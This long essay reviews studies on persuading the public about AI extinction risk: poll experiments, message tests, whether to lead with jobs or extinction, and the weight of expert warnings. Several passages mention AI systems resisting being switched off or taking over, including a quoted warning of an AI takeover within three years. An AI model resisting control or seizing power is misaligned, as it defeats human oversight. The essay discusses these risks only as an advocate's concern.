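People with buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. Young attributes this to two of the buttons reading "under 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem acceptable. The answer format therefore shifted the results more than the arguments did, so a campaigner comparing figures from two surveys needs to check that both used the same format.

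### When people also see the objections

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 80. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The reversal is hard to dismiss, but something else may have differed between the rounds, since Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to one version or the other.

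One reader called it embarrassing, as a human, that the mere presence of objections could reverse the result. But lowering an estimate after reading a good objection may be reasonable, since estimates in these polls started high (mean 24%, median 11%) and many people had probably never heard anyone dispute the danger in detail. The same reader suggested following each objection with a response, which might cancel the effect of learning that objections exist.

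Most of these studies measured people's opinions before they had heard any counterargument, but a real listener may hear one from a colleague the next morning. Advocates will probably see a smaller effect than the studies found for one-sided messages.

### An hour at Harvard

One audience became more worried even after hearing objections. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Unlike the people who read a list of objections, this audience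 had Soares there to answer each one.

Participants estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

The average is a better guide to the shift than the median, which the paper's summary emphasizes more. The median went from 50% to 70%, which sounds like a far bigger change than the change in the average. But people chose from seven ranges, and the median is the range picked by the middle person, so it can jump by 20 points when only a few people change their answers.

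People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The top row's 60% is only nine people and the bottom row's 20% is two, though it makes sense that an argument would shift opinion most among people who haven't heard it. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose minds had just changed might have underestimated how much they knew before, and that alone could produce some of the pattern.

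The study has no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker, who runs an institute focused on the danger he described. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started at 50%. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 have no matching second one. If the people least persuaded by the talk left early, the average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure to give a higher answer, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove.

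People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. The researchers read this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. This is weak evidence, because a confident speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right.

### Which argument moved people most

In the AI Impacts polls, the three arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control. Grace and Young called them human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, and speed. Human non-alignment is the argument that people who broadly agree today might, with far more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. Arguments about AI systems as rivals came next, including the second species argument behind the gorilla comparison. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the exact order is unreliable,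 but the broad pattern fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear people misusing AI than fear AI acting on its own.

The argument from expert opinion came last, which surprised Grace because advocates use it constantly. The wording may explain this. Participants read that experts give extinction substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", but the median participant's estimate was 11%. Many people were therefore learning that experts were less worried than they were, and some may have lowered their own estimates. Readers proposed this explanation independently. Quoting particular experts with much higher estimates would be a good test of it, as one reader suggested.

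Noah Wilson got a different result for experts in *Effective AI Outreach*. In a pilot study in early 2025, he had 100 Americans each read one of four texts, with 25 people per text. Twenty were his friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. He scored their answers from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), and scored their support for regulation the same way.

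| Text | Average time spent | Concern | Support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes goals literally and seeks power | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| The eight-year-old heir | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The expert text ranked second for concern and took half as long to read as the other three did on average. It also included the 5% figure, saying that most surveyed researchers had estimated at least that much. But Wilson didn't ask anybody for a probability, so his readers had no number of their own to move towards 5%. This supports the readers' explanation of the earlier result only weakly, because the differences between Wilson's four texts weren't statistically significant.

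The heir text retold Cotra's story of the child who inherits a trillion-dollar company. After reading it, 52% of people were moderately or much more concerned, but only 8% were much more concerned, the smallest share for any of the four texts. The story of gradual loss of control scored highest, and Wilson sensibly treats its lead as something to test with a larger sample.

Wilson is less cautious about the overall result. Seventy-nine percent of his participants said they were more concerned, and he calls it a definitive finding that short texts can influence people. But he didn't measure concern before the reading. He only asked whether the reading had affected it, and offered one answer for less concerned, one for no change and three for more concerned. If participants had picked answers at random, 60% of them would have been counted as more concerned, and the average score would have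 been 1.0. The actual average was 1.5. The reading probably had some effect, but an advocate can learn very little about its size from the 79%.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, surveyed people before and after hearing the argument. Its *Paper Summary* covers a study by Alexia Georgiadis with 500 American and Dutch participants in ten surveys of 50. Each survey used an article or video, such as a CNN interview or a 500-word explanation from Vox. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

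Existential Risk Observatory dates that round to December 2022 and adds a second from April 2023, in which 350 Americans each saw one of seven items. The average estimate rose after every item, by about 4 points at the low end and by 11 for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The Observatory noticed that items from trusted outlets tended to do better. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. However, the items also differed in content and length, and a second *Time* article was among the weakest by the probability measure, while a Fox video was near the middle. Videos beat articles by an average of 4.8 points in the first round, but they also differed in content and length. To test whether trust or video matters, a study would have to present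 the same words under two logos, or as both a video and an article.

The Observatory's other main measure exaggerates the effect. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, and counted them as more aware if they added AI or moved it up the list after the article or video. On average, 40% did so in the first round. Anyone who has just read an article about AI causing extinction can name AI as a possible cause, so the question partly tests whether people were paying attention. When the Observatory counted the people whose probability estimates had risen, it also treated a fall as no effect. Under that rule, 20% of people in the main AI Impacts poll would count as more aware, and the 15% who became less worried would count as unaffected.

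### Experiments with a comparison group

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a much bigger test, which Scott Alexander ran on his blog's readers. More than 3,000 people each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays made the case for AI risk, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation.

Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. The four AI essays didn't differ significantly in their effect, although one was only about a fifth as long as the others.

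Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Readers were most doubtful that AI would reach human level before 2100 (5.7 out of 10 before reading) and that it would then become superintelligent within a year (4.8). They already thought it fairly likely that a hostile superintelligence would beat us. The essays raised most of these answers by a few tenths of a point. An advocate in 2016 had to spend much of the conversation on whether such machines were coming at all, which takes less argument now that people have seen ChatGPT.

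Assigning people by birth date is close enough to random. Alexander gave only half the participants a questionnaire beforehand in case it influenced their later answers, but it made no difference. However, the participants were readers who liked his writing, and 60% already knew the subject fairly well. Among the 38% with only a little familiarity, answers rose by 0.8 points, which is in the same direction as the Harvard result but wasn't clearly different from the average. A commenter also pointed out that people could tell which essays were meant to persuade them and might have answered politely, which a placebo on an unrelated topic doesn't rule out.

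The shortest message with a comparison group was one sentence long. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, tested two sentences on Americans, one about progress and one warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read the warning, 59% among those who read about progress and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures tested in the same study, including menacing robots from films, had no effect on opinion.

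Longer texts shifted opinion more in a framing experiment published in Science Communication in 2025. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, others one on its benefits, and a control group only a short definition. On a seven-point scale, readers of the negative article rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.8 points lower than the control group did. Their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. The positive article raised expectations by 0.4 points and didn't reduce support for regulation.

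Those are fairly large effects, but the article didn't argue for existential risk. It warned about things like surveillance, medical errors and students who never learn to write, and the main questions covered the same subjects. The groups are also not quite comparable, because the researchers removed anybody who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip. That left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the others. If the groups started out equal, the rule removed more than a third of the article readers and kept the more patient ones.

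### The results side by side

| Study | When | Message | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 2016 | Essay | Unrelated essay | Concern up 0.5 on a 1–10 scale |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | December 2022 | Article or video | None | Estimate up 6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second round | April 2023 | Article or video | None | Estimate up about 4 to 11 points; concern up 0.7 to 1.5 on a 0–10 scale |
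| AI Impacts, main round | 2024 | Written argument | Music argument, not subtracted | Estimate up 1.3 points |
| Science Communication experiment | May 2024 | Mock news article | Definition of AI only | Expected effects of AI 0.8 lower on a 1–7 scale |
| Wilson | Early 2025 | Text of a few minutes | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | One-hour event | None | Estimate up 6 points |

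Among the studies that asked for a probability, the three without any control found average increases five to six times as large as the one in the AI Impacts poll. The Observatory also found larger increases in concern than Alexander did. Part of the gap must come from the messages, since an hour with an author should shift opinion more than a paragraph does, and the rest probably comes from the study design.

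In a before-and-after study, changes that come from thinking about the first question, or from wanting to please the researcher, get counted as persuasion. A control group given an unrelated text would show how much answers change without an argument, but measuring how much people change their answers to please the researcher requires something like the music argument.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tests whether conversations with an AI system weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Some participants instead chat with it about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs. This comparison guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low answers to be followed by more ordinary ones. People selected because they strongly believe something will, on average, report believing it a little less the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. Most of the AI risk studies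 did not select participants by their initial views, so they are less prone to this problem. But a canvasser who returns only to the residents who said they weren't worried at all will find some of them more worried, regardless of what the script said.

The Science Communication experiment shows that effects can be more than negligible even when measured against a control group. It's easier to make people more pessimistic about AI in general than to raise their estimate of the chance of extinction, and Hou and colleagues found roughly the same with their warning articles.

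### A month later, and several years later

Only Alexander checked whether the increase in concern lasted. After a month, about two-thirds of it remained (concern had risen by about 0.5 points, then fallen by about 0.2), and every group that had read about AI was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. This is encouraging for advocates, but only 2,347 of the original 3,627 respondents came back, and as readers of a blog that often discussed AI, they had more reminders than most people would.

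The Observatory didn't follow up with its participants and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that held for its first study, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4. No such figure exists for the Harvard audience.

Opinion has also shifted a good deal since most of these studies. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans on Prolific to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025, and the Observatory reports 34% in its latest survey, from 2026. It warns against reading much into the 34% alone, because some participants don't take the question seriously. Prolific's users also aren't typical Americans. One commenter noted that 74% of them had voted for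 Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure, and it makes the older results hard to apply now. In 2022, an article could introduce nearly all its readers to the idea that AI might end humanity. By 2026, about a third of the people in these surveys mentioned it unprompted. If people new to the idea change their opinions the most, the same article would now shift fewer readers' opinions.

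## Which harm to name: jobs, children or extinction

A speaker with only a minute has to choose which harm to mention first. Some advocates start with harms people can already see or easily imagine, such as losing a job to AI or having a child who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend. Others start with extinction because it worries them most.

In The Argument's poll, hardly any of the voters who thought extinction was likely treated AI as a top issue, so a speaker who wants people to act may gain little by convincing a few more people of the danger.

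### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for opening with near-term harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

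Jobs scored highest, children also did very well, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children got similar scores, which suggests that the theme's success doesn't depend much on clever wording.

The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they also warn of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Perhaps people find it easier to picture a terrorist with a weapon than an AI that nobody controls.

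### What a MaxDiff score can't show

This survey method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose between messages, which helps because many people would otherwise rate every message 8 out of 10. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it.

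With 1,063 people and 15 questions each, every message appeared about 3,500 times. The choices below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Message | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About jobs | 3,500 | 1,200 | 600 | +0.17 |
| About extinction | 3,500 | 700 | 1,100 | −0.11 |

A score of zero means people chose a message as best and as worst equally often. Every question produces one best and one worst, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add to zero. Whether people found all 18 messages convincing or all 18 dull, some would score above zero and some below. The method only ranks messages against each other, so an advocate can't use it to judge whether any of them is good enough to use.

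The survey also can't show that anybody changed their mind, because nobody measured people's beliefs before and after. The aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but the survey only recorded which messages they preferred. In separate focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, which counts against the paper's recommendation of jobs as a theme for mobilising the public.

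Three messages per theme is also very few. One of the mental health messages described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A weak sentence or two could also have lowered the average for existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues aren't neutral. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to find ways of mobilising people against AI risks. But they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, because they take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They still conclude that most people won't respond as they did.

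### Personal relevance and repeated doubling

The paper offers several explanations for the low score. One is the tendency to avoid thoughts of death, which belongs with the evidence on fear. Another is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

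Trippenbach and colleagues support this with internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed rare. In August 2025, newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches about AI and suicide jumped. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, from close to zero. This shows that a shocking news story gets attention, but a search for "AI regulation" could come from a worried parent, a student or an investor.

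Personal relevance doesn't explain the strength of the jobs theme very well. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Forty-seven percent of voters weren't worried at all that AI would take their own job within two years, and 27% were fairly or very worried. Yet in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Many people evidently worry more about other people's jobs than their own.

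*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is another difficulty because it affected public opinion even though almost none of its viewers had lived through a nuclear attack. The paper's answer is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That's plausible, but it means a catastrophe can feel real to people who have never experienced it, as long as they have something similar to compare it with.

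The remaining explanation is that people underestimate repeated doubling. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every six months. After four years it can complete tasks of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Somebody who expects the system to gain one hour every six months would predict nine hours. Their mistake is understandable, since most things in daily life grow roughly that way, but a warning that AI could soon outgrow human control will sound absurd to them.

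Experiments have repeatedly found this mistake, even among educated people who know about it. It is less clear whether it explains the low score for extinction, because the same doubling would also bring job losses sooner, so people who underestimate it should underestimate both dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates in the case of AI.

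### A petition about jobs

If jobs are the best theme for mobilising people, a story about job losses should make them more willing to sign something. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced one combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so skimming can't explain a weak result. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene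 and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions, each of which matched one of the statements.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement made people want the government to act, but it didn't make them more willing to act themselves. The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. That is true of two of the statements, but the one closest to a campaigner's script had no clear effect on signing. By a rough calculation, the experiment could have missed a rise in signing of about two points.

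The pessimistic statement also didn't make people more afraid for their own jobs. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference in policy views between the groups.

Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Part of the drop came from the design, because the link appeared on the last screen, some time after people had agreed to sign. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust any survey that asks which message would make people act. The researchers couldn't match signatures to statements, so the experiment can't show whether the pessimistic statement affected how many people signed.

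This is evidence against the idea that mentioning jobs is enough, but it doesn't show that extinction would work better, because no group read about extinction or children. Everyone, including the people who read no statement, had also just answered questions about robots, AI and employment. If merely thinking about jobs makes people more willing to sign, the experiment would not have shown it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

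Some critics object instead that talk of extinction, which they consider speculative, draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased loan decisions or fake sexual images of real people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British.

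Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

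The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results would look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. It didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

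The title is therefore slightly too confident, because the experiments found no consistent sign of distraction but didn't rule out a small effect. They are strong evidence against the idea that readers of extinction stories stop caring about bias or misinformation. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study to show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Rating worries after reading five headlines is very different from deciding what a parliament debates or what a foundation funds. People can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another, but a parliament that spends more time on one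 bill has less time for others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes one version of the critics' argument, in which warnings about extinction increase hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then caused more worry about extinction. To support their argument, the critics would need separate evidence about institutions.

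### What people agree with

An advocate might look for a message that most people already accept. Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations from five well-known people without naming them:

| Speaker | Message | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against ordinary workers and installs a rich elite | 44% |
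| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve life enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

In his quotation, the pope asks AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". He names no harm, yet 60% agreed with him, compared with 44% for Hawley's quotation about workers. But few people would disagree with the pope, since few want engineers with less moral judgement, while agreeing with Hawley means accepting that AI is undermining America. Majority support for a mild statement may be less useful to a campaigner than 44% support for a strong one.

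None of the five quotations contains a warning about extinction, so the test can't rank extinction against the other harms. Another question in the same survey comes closer to comparing near and far harms. Seventy percent of voters thought AI companies should be liable if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% thought so if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. When voters didn't have to choose between the two, they took an out-of-control system about as seriously as harm to a child. The institute has publicly opposed federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI, though it says it worded the questions as neutrally as possible.

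British results also suggest that a message can rank last without being rejected. For Diffusion's *UK Compass*, adults from a national survey in December 2025 listened to five recorded messages and moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment, with 50 as neutral. After ten seconds, the message about runaway risks from AI was at 54, while the other four were above 61. It finished at 66, the lowest final score but still well above neutral.

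People's reactions then dipped to just below 50 after the recording ended. But when they gave a considered rating, most groups scored the message higher than they had while listening, and an optimistic message about innovation got the lowest average. A canvasser can't count on that recovery, because a listener who is unconvinced after ten seconds may walk off.

In the focus groups, one woman called the idea scaremongering and compared it to fears that computers would fail in 2000. Diffusion concludes that campaigners should name a concrete harm, who is responsible and a remedy.

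That advice may matter more than the choice of harm. The runaway-risk message included a call for safeguards but little detail about them. Another message included a proposal for an independent regulator with the power to test AI systems and switch off unsafe ones. Support rose by 11 to 18 points in every group within 12 seconds as people heard the proposal. Switching off an unsafe system is a remedy for loss of control, so vague descriptions of that risk may put people off more than the subject itself. In another comparison, an argument for regulation labelled "takeover" did slightly better than one labelled "wealth" among the most populist groups.

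Jobs are a popular subject, but the wording of a message about them still matters. The message about workers opened with patriotic language about British workers, and some focus groups strongly disliked this opening and rejected it, though they agreed with the rest.

### Does concern about one harm carry over?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to go beyond jobs and children. They hope that pressure over these near harms will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For that to happen, either people's concern must spread from near harms to catastrophe, or the same laws must deal with both.

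Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. People who worry about one of these harms tend to worry about the others. But Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors.

Both can be right. Pupils who do well at maths tend to do well at English, but the two are separate subjects, and extra maths lessons won't necessarily improve anyone's essays. Similarly, making a listener more worried about jobs may not make them more worried about losing control of AI. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that worry spread somewhat from extinction to immediate harms, but the later ones gave this little support.

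The listener may not need to worry about extinction at all if the laws overlap. People in a July 2026 dial test supported six AI policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). But not every policy that answers a near harm also helps with loss of control:

| Policy | Near harm it addresses | Help against loss of control |
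|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Children's attachment to them | Hardly any |
| Making employers report layoffs caused by AI | Job losses | Hardly any |
| Making companies pay for harm | Bad advice, encouragement of suicide | Some, but nobody can sue after an extinction |
| Independent testing before release | Products that are unsafe for children | A good deal, if the tests also look for systems that resist control |

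Trippenbach and colleagues compare the process to environmental policy, in which separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They admit the comparison isn't a prediction. A campaign over children could end with parental controls on chatbots, and the public might then feel that politicians had dealt with AI. Campaigners would have used up the public's attention on a law that does nothing about the danger they fear most.

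Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes a growing coalition of trade unions, social conservatives worried about AI companions, environmentalists opposed to data centres and supporters of states' rights. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this coalition will help them or distract from the biggest risks. The coalition's members want different things. A union that wins protection for its workers, for example, has no particular reason to keep campaigning about extinction.

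### Is it honest to start with jobs?

Suppose an advocate worries mainly about extinction but talks on the doorstep only about jobs. Even if everything she says is true, the listener might feel tricked on learning what worries her most.

In the advocate's defence, people often choose what to mention according to who is listening. A doctor who fears that smoking will kill a patient can reasonably begin with the cough he came in about. The advocate may also sincerely care about unemployment. Her listener is entitled to his own priorities, and somebody who may lose his job next year isn't foolish to put that ahead of a disaster that might never happen. On this view, she is treating his concerns as seriously as her own.

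But the doctor would be wrong to leave out cancer altogether, because the patient needs to know about it to decide whether to quit. Likewise, an advocate would be wrong to leave out loss of control when seeking support for a policy whose main purpose is to prevent it. The listener may back a costly ban on more powerful AI systems because he thinks it will protect his job, when cheaper policies would protect it as well. He can't weigh the main reason for the ban if he never hears it. He might also learn the campaign's main purpose later, and then doubt what it told him about jobs.

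Starting with near harms also tempts speakers to exaggerate them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that a story about a tragic death can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but argue that these stories help raise AI's political importance "regardless of how common they may be". Even a true story could mislead listeners in this way, so an advocate who tells one should at least say that such deaths are rare, or that nobody knows how often they happen.

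Coalition partners may also expect an advocate to repeat complaints that she doesn't believe. The blogger thezvi says in a section heading of *AI #138 Part 2* that AI has many big issues and data centres' use of water isn't one of them. An advocate who agrees with him but tells an environmentalist that water is a serious problem is lying.

The better way to use near harms is as evidence for the larger argument. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking may end up with one that deepens a teenager's isolation, which is a real example of a system doing well by its score while harming the people it serves. That supports the step about goals. Job losses support the step about ability, because a system that can do most people's work has many of the skills that give people power. An advocate can make the connection in about twenty seconds:

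> I worry most about losing control of AI, but you'll probably notice its effect on jobs first. Companies want AI that can do almost any job without supervision. Nobody can reliably set its goals, and an AI that can do all our jobs may not need us.

The speaker says what he really thinks in the first sentence, so a listener who finds the idea far-fetched can discount the rest. The script still doesn't explain why such a system would resist being switched off, and "may not need us" could easily sound like another remark about unemployment. None of these experiments tested whether speakers lose support by admitting the larger worry at the start.

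## Expert warnings, probabilities and real incidents as evidence

People who say they worry about humans losing control of AI often hear "Says who?" or "Has anything like that ever happened?" They can answer in one sentence by naming worried experts, giving a probability or describing something an AI system has already done. Advocates usually cite experts, although the argument from expert opinion ranked last in the AI Impacts polls.

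### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

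The Center wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Researchers who share a worry may each keep quiet for fear of looking like a crank. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, told Roose that many people had voiced such worries only in private.

He also said the statement was so short because the Center hoped to unite experts who disagreed about what might go wrong and what to do about it, and he thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message. But the brevity limits what a speaker can prove with it. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it, as could people who fear AI systems themselves. A signatory might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still want governments to prepare. A speaker can accurately say that the heads of three leading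 AI companies signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with nuclear war, but not that the people building AI say it will kill us.

A list of signatures also can't show what share of experts agree, because nobody counted those who declined. Yann LeCun hadn't signed when Roose wrote, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that Meta's leaders hadn't either. The signatories included a congressman and a professor of climate science.

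Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence. The following year, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

### Company heads

The head of an AI company sees systems and test results that outsiders don't, but he also profits when people believe his product is enormously powerful. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the 2023 statement might be more hype. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models, which a rich company could obtain more easily than a new rival.

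A warning is weaker evidence if the speaker would probably have given it anyway. Suppose a company head would warn of extinction with 90% probability if the danger were serious, and with 60% probability if it weren't, because warnings attract attention. The warning multiplies the odds of serious danger by 90/60, or 1.5, so a listener who started at 10% should rise to only about 14%. A scientist with nothing to gain might give the warning with 60% probability if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't. That multiplies the odds by six, so the same listener should rise to 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a less knowledgeable witness can be more persuasive. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, is closer to the scientist than to the company head.

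Frightening people is an odd way to sell them something, which is a weakness in the hype theory. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how airlines in the 1930s kept mountains and night flying out of their advertisements because these might remind passengers of crashes. Gioino argues that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the mistake airlines learned to avoid, because his talk of safety leads people to think of danger. Her evidence is that the public distrusts AI, but that doesn't show that his warnings caused the distrust. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

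If Gioino is right, Anthropic loses customers because of the warnings, which makes the warnings more believable. But she also thinks they reassure investors and corporate buyers, who see them as a sign of diligence.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is in the company's S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Hype is unlikely in an S-1 because investors can sue over misleading claims. But the threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so the filing is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic thinks extinction is probable.

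A speaker who quotes company heads should expect the question "Then why are they building it?" The usual answer is that if they didn't, somebody less careful would, but a company that only wanted money would give the same answer.

### A warning from Toronto

Paul Christiano gave a more recent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes him as the former OpenAI researcher behind a technique that trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

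In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening, in which he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that Donald Trump would have no more hope of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military.

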